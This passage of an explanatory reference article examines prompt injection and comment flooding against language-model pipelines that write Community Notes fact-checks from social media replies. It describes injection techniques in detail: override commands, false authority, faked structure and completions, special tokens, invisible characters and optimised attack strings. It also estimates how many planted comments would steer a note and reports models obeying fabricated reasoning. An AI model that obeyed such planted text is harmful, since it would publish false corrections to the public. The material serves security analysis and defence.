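# Prompt injection and coordinated comment flooding against language models that write fact-checks

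## How does a language model turn comments into a fact-check?

Some automated fact-checking systems have a language model read the comments under a social media post and write a short correction from them. The approach relies on the fact that people who notice an error in a post often point it out in the replies, within minutes and sometimes with evidence. But anyone can reply, including people who want the correction to be wrong. They can write instructions to the model in a comment, give it false evidence, or post so many coordinated comments that these dominate what it reads. Tests of the best-documented system of this type did not include planted instructions or floods of comments, so much of the evidence on such attacks comes from similar systems.

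### Community notes and their delay

The corrections take the form of community notes, which are short texts that users write and rate to correct a post or add context. A platform shows a note under the post once raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X, formerly Twitter, began piloting the scheme in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar ones (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

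On X, volunteers propose notes and rate other people's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain that the algorithm looks for approval from people who disagreed in their past ratings, so a note that pleases only one camp isn't shown publicly, even if that camp is the majority. This requirement, the rating gate, applies equally to notes from AI note writers, the automated accounts that propose notes on X for human raters to judge.

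Slaughter and colleagues, whose work Miller and colleagues cite, found that reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after X attached a note. But X publishes only 9% of all notes, and these appear on average 26 hours after the post, according to a study by Truong and colleagues cited in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). Laprevotte also cites other research which found that roughly 80% of the engagement with a post has already happened by the time a note becomes visible.

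This delay comes from waiting for somebody to write a note and then for enough raters to approve it. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the first wait on 1,841 misleading posts, mostly from 2023 or earlier. The median time before anyone created a note was 9.7 hours.

Replies came much sooner. Zhang and colleagues counted 336,760 fact-checking comments among the 2,225,260 direct comments on the same posts, about 15%. A fact-checking comment disputes the post and gives a reason or evidence, whether or not the reason is true. The first one appeared after a median of six minutes, and it came before the first note on 99.4% of the posts. After 9.7 hours, posts had an average of 70 fact-checking comments but a median of only 15.5, so a minority of heavily disputed posts raises the average.

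These figures depend on which comments a classifier labeled as fact-checks, and a stricter test gives a smaller head start. Zhang and colleagues also looked for comments that linked to a known fact-checking site. They found 1,740 such links on 359 of the posts, and 49.8% of them appeared before the first note was created. Links to professional fact-checks were rarer than other quick replies, which were therefore mostly people's own arguments and observations.

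Early objections in the replies are also not unique to misleading posts. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison sample of 100 posts on which nobody had written or requested a note, 79% had a fact-checking comment within two hours. The misleading posts had many more such comments, with an average of 70 by the median note-creation time, compared with fewer than 9 in the comparison sample.

### Commenotes step by step

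A comment-to-note pipeline selects comments under a post and has a language model write a fact-check note from them. This can shorten the wait for a draft, but the note must still wait for raters. Zhang and colleagues described one such pipeline, Commenotes, in the first version of their paper in September 2025.

The first part is the filter stage, a classifier that decides which comments count as fact-checking comments. Running a large language model over millions of comments is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues used one only to produce training examples. They gave it a post and one comment, and asked it to answer 1 or 0 for whether the comment contained fact-checking information that pointed out an inaccuracy in the post. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers, training them further on this one task.

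That question is looser than the standard in the guidance for human annotators, which asked for a direct refutation of a specific claim, evidence that a reader could easily confirm, and a clear conclusion. One of the guidance's examples of a good fact-checking comment replies to a post that says the US national debt has doubled in five years. The comment cites Treasury figures showing a rise from about $22 trillion to $34.6 trillion, or 57%. The filter receives only the text of the post and the comment, with no Treasury data to check them against, so it could not distinguish this reply from one in the same form with invented figures.

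The later version of the paper gives the fullest account of how well such a filter works. Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 4.5 label 50,000 comments, 16.1% of them as fact-checks, and used the labeled comments to train five small models. The best was E5, which turns text into numerical representations of its meaning. It agreed with human labels on 91% of a test set of 100 comments, but only 15 of those comments were fact-checks, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 85%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67.

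Human annotators also found the task difficult. Agreement among the eight student assistants who labelled the comments rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.61 after they discussed their disagreements, most of which were about telling a bare contradiction from evidence. Zhang and colleagues deliberately favoured letting comments in, giving extra weight in training to the fact-checking examples and choosing E5 partly because it missed few of them. On the test comments, E5 flagged 18 where the annotators had flagged 15. This preference is sensible for a study of how early corrections appear, but in a pipeline that publishes text it makes a doubtful comment more likely to pass.

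A popular post can attract far more fact-checking comments than a model needs, so Commenotes gives the model a random sample of at most 300. The selection doesn't depend on who wrote a comment, how many people liked it or whether it cites anything.

The sampled comments then go to the summarising model, which reads them and writes the note. The prompt, which Zhang and colleagues published, opens with a short explanation of Community Notes. It tells the model to find information in the comments that shows something in the post is inaccurate, and to use it to write a note of at most 280 characters in unbiased, unargumentative language. The text of the post comes next, followed by the comments, separated only by line breaks. The closing instructions tell the model not to use the word "comments" in its answer and to "regard the comments as your own thoughts and opinions". They also require English,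 because Chinese models such as Qwen sometimes answered in Chinese. A length check follows.

Several features of this prompt affect how far the resulting note should be trusted. The prompt assumes that the post contains an error, and it does not ask the model to judge whether the commenters or the poster are right. It provides no search tool or outside source. Because the model adopts the comments as its own view and is not allowed to mention them, a reader cannot tell that the note is based on strangers' replies. The prompt also does not ask for a link. According to X's developer guide, every note submitted through its API must include a source URL, so a note from Commenotes might need a further step before X would accept it.

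The layout of the prompt also allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and Commenotes separates comments only with line breaks. In a harmless example, a reply might dispute a date in the post and then ask whoever is summarising the thread to write in rhyme. If the model wrote the note in verse, the injection would have worked. Without that request, the reply could still mislead the model by giving a false date, but that would be ordinary misinformation because it would contain no instruction. Zhang and colleagues named prompt injection and coordinated comment flooding as risks and stated that they had not tested Commenotes against either.

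### What "useful" meant

Without an attacker, Commenotes did well by the measures its designers chose. They had it write notes from the comments made in a post's first two hours and judged 85.8% of the notes useful. In a separate study, 144 participants read posts with notes and rated the notes. That study used three summarising models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The best of them had a win rate of 70.1% over notes by human contributors, where 50% would have meant a tie. Neither the post's topic nor the participants' political stance significantly affected the ratings.

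The 85.8% comes from the experimenters' own labels, and their labeling guidelines did not require a useful note to be true. The note had to point out an inaccuracy, a misleading claim or a lack of context, and support this with a reason, evidence or relevant information. The experimenters explicitly told annotators not to assess whether the evidence was valid, and accepted a good-faith attempt to provide some.

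In one of the guidelines' worked examples, a post claims that lightning in a video of an earthquake in Turkey proves that NATO or the United States attacked with a secret weapon. The note replies that there was a thunderstorm in the area beforehand and that electrical faults cause bright flashes. The guidelines class the note as useful because it offers specific and plausible alternative explanations. The decision did not depend on whether there had been a thunderstorm. In a contrasting example, a reply calls a post about looting in Memphis fake and tells people to stop the propaganda. It does not count as useful because it gives no reason.

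At the start of the pipeline, a classifier checks that a comment gives a reason, and at the end, a person labels the note "useful" if it gives one. No step checks whether the reason is true. The pipeline can still produce good notes when most commenters are sincere and reasonably well informed, as they may have been on these posts, and the win rate suggests that readers liked the notes. But participants in a preference study can judge clarity, tone and apparent relevance much more easily than a fact about the weather in Turkey. A fluent note based on a false comment could therefore be labeled "useful" and also be preferred by readers.

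### How the paper changed

The later version of the paper, which includes posts sampled in April 2026, drops the synthesis experiment, the usefulness score and the user study. Zhang and colleagues now argue that fact-checking comments appear early and that a classifier can find them. They recommend using these comments mainly to decide which posts to review first. A post that quickly gathers many of them would move up the queue for human or algorithmic review, much as posts do now when users press X's button to request a note.

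They warn that false debunking and manipulation can exploit the filter, because it detects whether a comment is meant as a fact-check, not whether it is accurate. In their example, a flood of factual-sounding comments under a post about a real violent event insists that the event is fake. They add that publishing the detector's features could help malicious people write comments that imitate the style of a fact-check. Comments should therefore not count as verification.

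If anything, the revised definition of a fact-checking comment makes imitation easier. The original guidance required evidence that a reader could confirm, while the revised definition requires a stance against the post and some substance behind it, such as "image is photo-shopped".

Using comments to decide which posts to review first is less ambitious than using them to write notes, and mistakes do less harm. A flood of false comments that pushes an accurate post up the queue wastes some of a reviewer's time, but if the same flood reaches a summarising model, its claims can end up in the draft. A raw count of fact-checking comments would, however, pick out popular posts as well as misleading ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of such comments on a post rose almost in step with its general popularity (a rank correlation of 0.89), while their share of all comments fell slightly.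 A raw count would also miss some subjects, since posts about finance drew fewer of these comments, and it would favour posts with images or video, which drew more.

Zhang and colleagues still suggest that software could extract recurring counter-claims and links from the comments and use them to draft notes. They say this might help X's own AI projects.

### Systems that read something else

A language model can also work from existing notes instead of comments, as in *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that for 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, X never shows any. Often the proposals each contain part of the story, or make a sound point in a tone that puts half the raters off. To combine them, Supernotes gives GPT-4o-mini the post and different selections of the notes that call it misleading and still lack enough ratings, along with the ratings and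 descriptive tags people gave those notes. GPT-4o-mini then writes 100 candidates. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how a random jury of raters would receive each candidate, and Supernotes selects the one with the highest score.

In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. When De and colleagues compared Supernotes with plain summaries by the same language model, participants rated the Supernotes more helpful in 61.5% of cases, so the simulated jury contributed something beyond good summarising. As with Commenotes, recruited readers judged only how helpful the notes were, and the system does not independently check whether the underlying notes are true.

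Planting text in the notes that feed a Supernote is harder, though. Anyone can comment, but X lets people write notes only after they have built a record of successfully rating other people's notes. De and colleagues also discard any candidate that contains a link absent from the original notes, or that fails a test for neutral language or speculation. An attacker would first have to become a contributor and propose a note in public, where raters could mark it down.

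X now runs a system that fetches comments. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok, the platform's own language model, drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) describes the process. When an established note writer flags a post, the system collects the post, its comments, any images or video, and the existing notes. Grok then evaluates the post's accuracy and writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that look like spam, are not in English, have an unusual style, or score poorly on a model's estimate of accuracy. If a draft fails, the system tries again, up to ten times.

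Grok's collaborative notes are the nearest thing in public use to a system that turns comments into notes, but it is hard to say how near, because De and colleagues do not specify what Grok does with the comments. It might take claims from them, use them as leads for its own research or give them almost no weight. Their study of 19,146 collaborative notes deals mainly with what happens once a draft exists. Contributors then submit suggestions, a second source of free text, and a language model decides which to adopt. Nearly half of the suggestions, 48.8%, contained neither a link nor a claim that anyone could check independently. Grok adopted criticisms of sources most often, in 37.7% of cases, and value judgements hardly ever. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes were rated helpful enough to show to the public, compared with 9.0% of notes by humans and 14.1% of notes by AI note writers.

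A much larger share of the notes that people see comes from the Community Writer, an AI note writer built by X's own Community Notes team. Miller and colleagues, who belong to that team, report that it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed between June 2 and June 29, 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues turned to comments to shorten the wait for a draft, and X has to that extent shortened it by a different method.

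The Community Writer researches each post itself rather than summarising the comments. It uses two language models, Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. Both start from the post, search the web, open pages and images, and search X for posts, profiles and video. Either can decline to propose a note if it concludes that the post needs no added context or if it finds no adequate source. Other models screen the drafts before submission, and the notes must then pass the same rating gate as everyone else's. Miller and colleagues do not describe the system as routinely reading the reply thread.

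Users still influence the system in several ways. The feed of candidate posts depends on how many people request a note and on less formal signals, such as replies that ask Grok whether a post is true. People who request a note can also suggest sources by linking to posts on X that they think explain the error, and the specially trained model's prompt includes a list of the most frequent suggestions. Replies are public posts too, so either model may find them while searching X for evidence.

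## Where can an attacker get in, and how many comments does it take?

An attacker might have any of four goals. The first is to reverse a note, so that it defends a false post or replaces the post's error with another. The second is to keep a note from appearing. The third is to get a false note put under a true post. The fourth is only to plant a link, so that a scam or propaganda site appears under a popular post as the source for a correction.

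The easiest way in is to reply to the post from one account. Someone with many accounts can also make a claim look widely shared, request notes, and rate notes if some of the accounts belong to Community Notes contributors. The post's author can reach the summarising model without passing the filter, because the prompt includes the post itself. X also lets the author limit who can reply, which cuts off the comments from which a note could come.

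### From the post to the published note

Commenotes has no live method for choosing posts. In *Commenotes*, the first version of their paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an existing collection of posts with notes and later added posts on which users had requested a note. A working service would need a signal like these requests, and on X any account with a verified phone number can make them. Under the pilot rules in X's *Request a Note* guide, an account could initially make five requests a day. X alerted its top note writers once a post had five requests or one for every 25,000 views, whichever was more. Five accounts could therefore trigger an alert for a post with up to 125,000 views, and a post with a million views needed 40.

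Few posts reach five requests without coordination. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that users had requested notes on 2.4 million posts by May 2025, but only 6.3% of these had five or more requests. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) found that displaying requests sped up note writing by top writers.

AI note writers can receive a post after even less activity. In June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, a single request put a post into the second-largest of X's four feeds for these writers. A single question to Grok about the post was enough for the largest, which received about 24,000 posts a day. X's own Community Writer discarded most posts in the largest feed before drafting, but it skipped this step for the smallest feed, where every post had several requests. Its check on whether raters would find a draft helpful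 also became more lenient as demand for a note rose. False demand could therefore get a true post to the writer and lower the standard for the draft. X limits this by considering how people's earlier requests turned out.

Requesting notes is most useful to an attacker who wants a false note on a true post or a link under a popular post. An attacker who wants to reverse a note can often wait for sincere users to request it, and one who wants to prevent a note gains nothing from adding requests. Collaborative Notes are harder to trigger. De and colleagues report that to start a draft, a contributor needs a writing impact score of at least 10, which is earned by writing helpful notes.

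The attacker's goals differ most in difficulty at the filter stage. The filter passes comments that dispute the post, which is what an attacker would write to get a false note onto a true post. A comment that defends a false post disputes nothing, so the filter should discard it. To reverse a note, the attacker would have to present the defence as a correction, for instance by disputing a minor date while treating the post's main claim as established. An instruction to the model or a link would also need to accompany a plausible objection. Preventing a note is difficult at this stage because planted comments cannot remove the honest ones.

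The summarising model then writes a note from the comments. To get a false note on a true post, an attacker needs a planted claim to be the most usable objection in the prompt. To reverse a note, the attacker needs the model to use the planted material over honest corrections, or to follow an instruction to ignore those corrections. To prevent a note, the attacker could try to trigger a refusal, since Zhang and colleagues observed that the model sometimes output a statement that it could not synthesize one.

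A link in a comment could end up in the note. Commenotes removes user mentions from comments, but Zhang and colleagues describe no step that removes links. X requires a source link, so anyone who connected such a pipeline to its API would have a reason to take links from the comments. Several accounts could also try to get the same post onto the Community Writer's list of suggested sources.

Miller and colleagues report that a note generally needs at least ten ratings before X can show it but only five before X can mark it as not helpful, so blocking a note can take fewer raters than publishing one. The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when a model predicts that they will fail, which can happen after three or four ratings if the predicted chance of failure is high enough. A few hostile contributors might therefore get a good note deleted by rating it unhelpful early. The model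 receives the ratings grouped by the raters' usual viewpoints, which could reduce the effect of hostile ratings from one side, but Miller and colleagues do not report testing it against coordinated ratings.

For the other three goals, the attacker needs the note to win approval. A planted link must also pass any source checks. X's admission test for AI note writers requires at least 95% of their links to open, which a malicious page can satisfy. For posts with images or video, the Community Writer also compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the source.

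### Matching the honest comments

The calculations below are this reference's own. They use figures from *Commenotes*, and nobody has checked them by attacking the system.

Suppose F comments pass the filter and the summarising model accepts at most m = 300. Commenotes chooses among them at random, so the model reads any given comment with probability min(1, m/F). In Zhang and colleagues' data, 83.3% of posts had fewer than 300 comments of any kind in their first two hours, so on those posts the model would read every comment that passed the filter.

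The average post received 277 comments in that time, of which 24 were fact-checking comments. If all 24 reached the model and the filter passed 90% of the planted ones, an attacker would need to post about 27 comments (24 / 0.9) to match them. The table repeats the calculation for other pass rates and for posts with fewer honest comments. These smaller counts are also averages from *Commenotes*, rounded to eight fact-checking comments among the first 60 comments on a post and two among the first 15.

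| Share of planted comments that pass the filter | Needed to match 24 honest comments | Needed to match 8 | Needed to match 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| 50% | 48 | 16 | 4 |
| 25% | 96 | 32 | 8 |
| 10% | 240 | 80 | 20 |

The attacker would need to post about three times as many comments as honest users do to supply three-quarters of what the model reads. One honest comment with a good source might also affect the model's fact-check more than many vague ones, so matching the number of honest comments may not give the attacker equal influence.

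A pass rate of 90% is plausible for a planted comment that looks like a real fact-check, since the filter in *Commenotes* passed 90.7% of the fact-checking comments in its test. The 10% row is closer to what careless comments would achieve, because the filter also wrongly passed about 11% of the comments that weren't fact-checks. That 11% is an estimate based on the 90.7% figure, the filter's overall accuracy (89.5%) and the share of passed comments that were fact-checks (82.9%). The same three figures imply that about 37% of the test comments were fact-checks.

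Only about 9% of comments in real threads are fact-checks, so those mistakes add up. On the average post, the filter would pass about 22 of the 24 fact-checking comments along with 28 others. These stray comments would dilute a flood somewhat, so an attacker who wanted to match the number of other comments in the prompt would need to post about 56, assuming 90% passed the filter. But many of the stray comments would contain nothing the model could use in a note.

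Most posts would need fewer planted comments than the average suggests. The median was 15.5 fact-checking comments after 9.7 hours and could not have been higher after two hours, so at a 90% pass rate, 18 planted comments would match the honest ones on at least half of the posts. Zhang and colleagues describe no step that removes duplicates or limits comments per account, so one person could post all 18 unless X's own spam controls blocked them.

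On a post with no honest fact-checking comments, one planted comment that passes the filter is the model's only evidence. At a 90% pass rate, a single attempt would usually be enough. At 50%, five attempts would give a 97% chance that at least one passed, if the filter's decisions were independent. Decisions on copies of the same text would not be, since the filter would probably treat them alike.

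True posts are especially exposed to this. Readers who know that a post is accurate may defend it in the replies, but the filter is designed to discard comments that don't dispute the post. The prompt would then contain an attacker's false objections without most of the answers to them, even if the post had hundreds of well-informed replies.

### Whether Commenotes had a minimum

One passage in *Commenotes* suggests a higher barrier. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 124 recent posts and reported that it could not proceed on 40 because each had fewer than 25 fact-checking comments. They called this a quality-control step. If the system enforced a minimum of 25, an attacker could not get it to write a note on a quiet post with only one or two comments.

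The rest of the paper makes this unlikely. The method it describes has a maximum number of comments but no minimum, and the published prompt doesn't mention a minimum either. In another experiment, the system wrote notes from the first 60 comments on each post, which contained about eight fact-checking comments on average, and the experimenters judged 73.9% of those notes useful. A threshold of 25 would also have excluded more than half of the posts in the main collection even after 9.7 hours.

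Of the 40 cases, 24 had no fact-checking comments at all, which is enough to explain why the system produced nothing for them. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why it also produced nothing for the other 16, which had between 1 and 24 comments. The figure of 25 probably describes the posts that failed, although they may have applied a cutoff in that one test.

A real minimum would offer limited protection, because planted comments would count towards it. If a post had one honest fact-checking comment, an attacker could add 24 more to reach a minimum of 25 and trigger a note. The attacker would then control 96% of the material used to write it.

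### One comment or a large share

Comment flooding depends on the number of planted comments. Their claims compete with those in honest comments, so the attacker needs enough of them to make the false version look like the main objection. Research on systems that retrieve passages to answer questions gives some support for this. Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) point out in *ObliInjection* that earlier attacks on such systems did well when planted passages made up most of what the model read, but that success dropped sharply when they were a minority.

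Random sampling does not reduce that weight. If A of the F comments that pass the filter are planted, a random sample of 300 contains 300 × A/F planted comments on average, which is the same share as before. For example, if a post has 24 honest comments and 576 planted ones, the model would see about 12 honest comments and 288 planted ones, so the attacker's share would stay at 96%. In any one sample of 300, chance would rarely move the share by more than six percentage points.

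Zhang and colleagues chose random sampling to avoid bias, because it gives the model a representative selection of comments. But if one person wrote most of the comments, that person's comments will usually make up most of the sample too. A large enough flood also makes the model miss honest comments. In the example, a reply linking to the document that settles the matter would have only a 50% chance of reaching the model.

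Prompt injection needs far fewer comments than flooding because a single instruction can work without outweighing the other comments. Wang and colleagues tested this on summaries of product reviews by planting one altered review among 100 and shuffling the order. They counted an attack as successful if the summary contained the word "useless". When they used text optimized by computer against the target model, the success rate averaged 99.0% across seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public. A combination of simple commands succeeded only 5.9% of the time.

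One comment in a hundred can therefore be enough, but only if its wording works on the model. The reviews in this experiment also did not have to pass a filter. In Commenotes, the classifier would first have to label the optimized text as a fact-check, and nobody has tested whether it would.

Repeating an instruction seems to add little once a model has read it. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), which studied language models that review scientific papers, found that changing the number of injected prompts in a paper had minimal effect on the chance of a score of 8. In a comment-to-note pipeline, copies would instead help an attacker get past the sampling. If 3,000 comments passed the filter, the model would have only a 10% chance of reading any given one, and an attacker would need about 22 copies for a 90% chance that it read at least one. Few threads are that large. With the average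 mix of comments and the filter's estimated errors, a post would need about 1,700 replies in two hours before the cap excluded any comments. Below that level, the model would read any injected comment that passed the filter, even if there were no copies.

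## How can a single comment give orders to the model?

A language model reads its instructions and the comments as a single stream of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Developers can divide this stream with role tags, which label text as coming from the system, the user or an outside source such as a web page. They train models to follow instructions from the system and the user, and to use outside text only as information. Prompt injection succeeds when this training fails and the model follows instructions contained in a comment.

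### Why a model can mistake a comment for an instruction

Models judge where text comes from largely by how it sounds, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Changing the tags made almost no difference to how the probes classified the model's reasoning. The average probability they gave to its being the model's reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text.

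They also tested whether style causes the mistake. They added fabricated reasoning, written in the style of the target model's own, to requests for harmful content. Six OpenAI models that almost always refused the plain requests complied with the altered ones about 60% of the time. When another model reworded the fabricated reasoning but kept the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked nearly as well as plausible ones, which suggests the models were not evaluating the argument at all.

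Commenotes gives its summarising model few cues for telling comments from instructions, and its prompt even includes a sentence telling the model to treat the comments as its own thoughts. Zhang and colleagues probably meant this sentence to set the voice of the note, but a model that follows it would be making something close to the error that Ye and colleagues provoked on purpose. Nobody has measured whether the sentence makes injection easier.

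An attacker still has to fit the instruction into a reply, which X limits to 280 characters for ordinary accounts. The average comment in Zhang and colleagues' data had 32.2 tokens, or roughly 130 characters, so a reply of typical length would leave room for another sentence or two. Other users can see the reply and may report it or warn people about it. But Commenotes uses comments from the first two hours and does not factor in reactions to them, so a warning may come too late.

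The filter stage uses a classifier, E5, that classifies each comment by how closely it resembles the fact-checking comments in its training data. It does not follow instructions, so a comment cannot order E5 to let it through. A bare command resembles the training comments very little, so an attacker would need to attach it to a plausible objection.

### Commands and faked endings

Researchers have used much the same handwritten techniques since *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), which described several of them in a common notation. The simplest is a plain command added to the data, which relies on the model's training to follow instructions. The command fits easily in a reply, but anyone who reads the thread can see it.

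A second technique adds a statement that earlier instructions no longer apply. Instructions can legitimately change during a conversation, and the attacker exploits the model's tendency to accept such changes. This wording is also the easiest for people and software to recognise. In a related technique, which *BASIS* (2026) includes in its tests, the attacker falsely claims to be an administrator or the system itself. Under a post, this might be a reply posing as a message from the Community Notes team. The claim is short enough for a comment, but other users could identify it as impersonation.

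Attackers can also fake the end of the data. The escape-character attack puts line breaks or tabs before the command so that it seems to belong to a new part of the prompt. Commenotes is poorly protected against this because it separates comments only with line breaks, which people can also type in a reply. Zhang and colleagues describe no step that removes line breaks from replies. To adapt the earlier reply that disputes a date and asks for verse, an attacker would only need to add a blank line before the request and copy the tone of the closing instructions in the published prompt.

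In a fake-completion attack, the planted text contains an apparent answer to the original task, followed by a new task. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) explains that the false answer makes the system treat the first task as complete. In a comment-to-note pipeline, the false answer would be a finished note, which is a short correction with a reason. The filter passes exactly that kind of text, so this technique needs less disguise than the others. The model might also copy the false note without following any further command. That would be a content attack, but it might serve the attacker just as well.

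*Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) compared these techniques on three small open-weight models with no defence. The combined attack uses line breaks, an instruction to ignore earlier text and a false answer.

| Technique | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 10.6% | 92.5% | 85.9% |
| Command to ignore earlier text | 53.4% | 95.9% | 91.1% |
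| Line breaks or similar characters | 88.3% | 100% | 81.7% |
| Faked completion | 75.3% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Combined | 86.0% | 100% | 92.3% |

Success rates vary more between models than between techniques. On Llama 3 8B, putting special characters before the command raised the success rate from about 10% to almost 90%, while Qwen2 7B followed nearly every command. These models are old and small, and the rates are too high to use as estimates for a current system.

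Those success rates are also too high for a busy thread. Handwritten attacks are usually designed for planted text that comes last, and they become much less effective when other text follows. When Wang and colleagues put the combined attack into one of 100 shuffled product reviews, it never worked on four of their seven models and worked at most 16.4% of the time on the other three. When they put it into one of six news articles, the average success rate rose to 22.2%, with 87.5% on the most susceptible model, Qwen3-4B. In Commenotes, a comment never comes last, because the closing instructions follow all the comments. A post with only a few fact-checking comments is closer to the six-article test than to the 100-review test.

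### Special tokens, invisible characters and split instructions

Chat models use special tokens, reserved symbols that mark where a message begins and ends and who wrote it. If an attacker could insert the real symbols, a comment could appear to the model as a separate message from the user or the system. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MetaBreak*, note that these symbols are public for open-weight models but not for proprietary ones, where outsiders cannot insert them directly into a chatbot conversation. Commenotes has used both kinds of model for summarising, including the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B and the proprietary GPT-4o. A string of these symbols is short but looks odd in a public reply, and the filter was not designed to assess it. An attacker can also imitate the symbols in ordinary characters, such as with a made-up closing tag, without knowing the real ones.

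An attacker could use invisible characters to hide an instruction to the model in a reply that looks like an ordinary objection to other users. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some that screens do not display but software can read. The attack would work only if neither X nor the pipeline strips those characters. The only cleaning Zhang and colleagues describe is removing user mentions. The filter and the summarising model also convert text into tokens differently, so one might drop characters that the other reads.

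An attacker can also hide an instruction by encoding it or splitting it into harmless-looking parts that the model puts together. Splitting it across several comments makes it easier to stay within the length limit, but every part has to get through the filter. If each of three parts has a 90% chance, all three get through 73% of the time. At 50% each, that falls to 12.5%. Each part would also need its own objection to the post, and the model would have to connect the parts across any comments between them. In a thread large enough for random sampling, the pipeline could also lose one of the parts. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, list splitting and encoding as known techniques but did not test them separately.

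### Text optimised by algorithm

An attacker can also let a computer search for the wording. On the risk of prompt injection, Zhang and colleagues cite an early example, *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024). The attacker first chooses a target response R. The search then looks for a string S that makes R as probable as possible when the model reads it after an instruction I and some data D. In symbols, it minimises

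Σₙ Σₘ −log P(Rₙₘ | Iₙ, Dₘ, S)

where the sums run over several instructions and pieces of data. Using more than one of each matters because the attacker usually does not know the exact prompt, and a string that works on a single example may fail on the next.

The method needs access to the model's parameters. At each step, the algorithm calculates which token replacements in S seem most likely to make the target response more probable. It also uses information from the previous step, so that one unusual batch of examples does not affect the search too much. It then tests a sample of replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions in their experiments, which attacked Llama 2 7B Chat on seven tasks, including summarising. With five training examples, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time on average, while the handwritten attacks used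 for comparison were no longer effective.

Liu and colleagues distinguished three goals an attacker may have: a fixed response whatever the user asked, a fixed statement followed by a normal answer, or an answer that fits the request but includes the attacker's content. The third is the most useful for attacking a fact-check, because a note that discusses the post attracts less suspicion than one that changes the subject.

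Their strings were 150 tokens long by default, or about 600 characters at roughly four characters a token. That is more than twice what an ordinary account can post in one reply. Optimised text also tends to look like random fragments of words and punctuation, which other users would notice even if they did not understand its purpose.

Wang and colleagues adapted the method to material from many people, where the attacker does not know the order of the pieces. Their algorithm averages the loss over random orders of the planted text and a set of synthetic reviews. This helped the attack reach an average success rate of 99.0% with one planted review among 100, compared with 90.8% when they optimised for a single fixed order. The wording also worked 97.1% of the time on products they had not used in the search. For most of the models, the search took less than four hours on one data-centre processor.

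Proprietary models were harder to attack. Text optimised on five open-weight models succeeded 24.0% of the time on GPT-4o. The rate rose to 95.2% when the researchers also sent GPT-4o 120,000 queries and used the token probabilities that its programming interface returned. The resulting text worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash 87.3% of the time. An attacker therefore does not need a model's parameters, although the queries take money and preparation.

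Putting ordinary writing in front of the optimised text might help it get past the filter. When Wang and colleagues did this with an ordinary review, keeping the total length the same, the attack still succeeded 94.4% of the time. An objection to a post might provide similar cover, but a product review can be much longer than a reply on X.

In the main test, 93.1% of the summaries that counted as successes consisted of exactly the sentence the attacker had chosen, a declaration that the product was useless. A note like that would give readers no information about the post, and a person who checked it would probably see that something had gone wrong.

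### Faked structure in security summaries

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) also counted less obvious failures. They studied language models that help security teams read logs, the records a computer system keeps of its traffic. Intruders write part of these logs, because the system stores the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. The model must then assess an attack from text the attacker supplied. A pipeline that turns comments into notes has a similar problem when some commenters want to distort the note.

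Pandey and Bhujang tested whether injections could change how GPT-4o-mini labelled log entries, summarised them or recommended responses. They generated 200 entries for each task, 120 of which recorded attacks such as attempts to break into a database. They added an injection to each of the 120 and had the model process the entries one at a time. In the summary task, the injection counted as successful if the model accepted the instruction, left out the attack or called the entry harmless when the record showed otherwise.

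They compared four conditions. In the first, the prompt gave the model a role and the plain log, with no defence. In the second, tags surrounded each field and a warning in the prompt described the contents as untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious keywords. The fourth kept the tags and the warning, dropped the filter, and forced the output into a fixed template. The success rates for summaries were as follows.

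| Type of injection | No defence | Tags and warning | Keyword filter added | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore instructions | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Faked structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Text made to look encoded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

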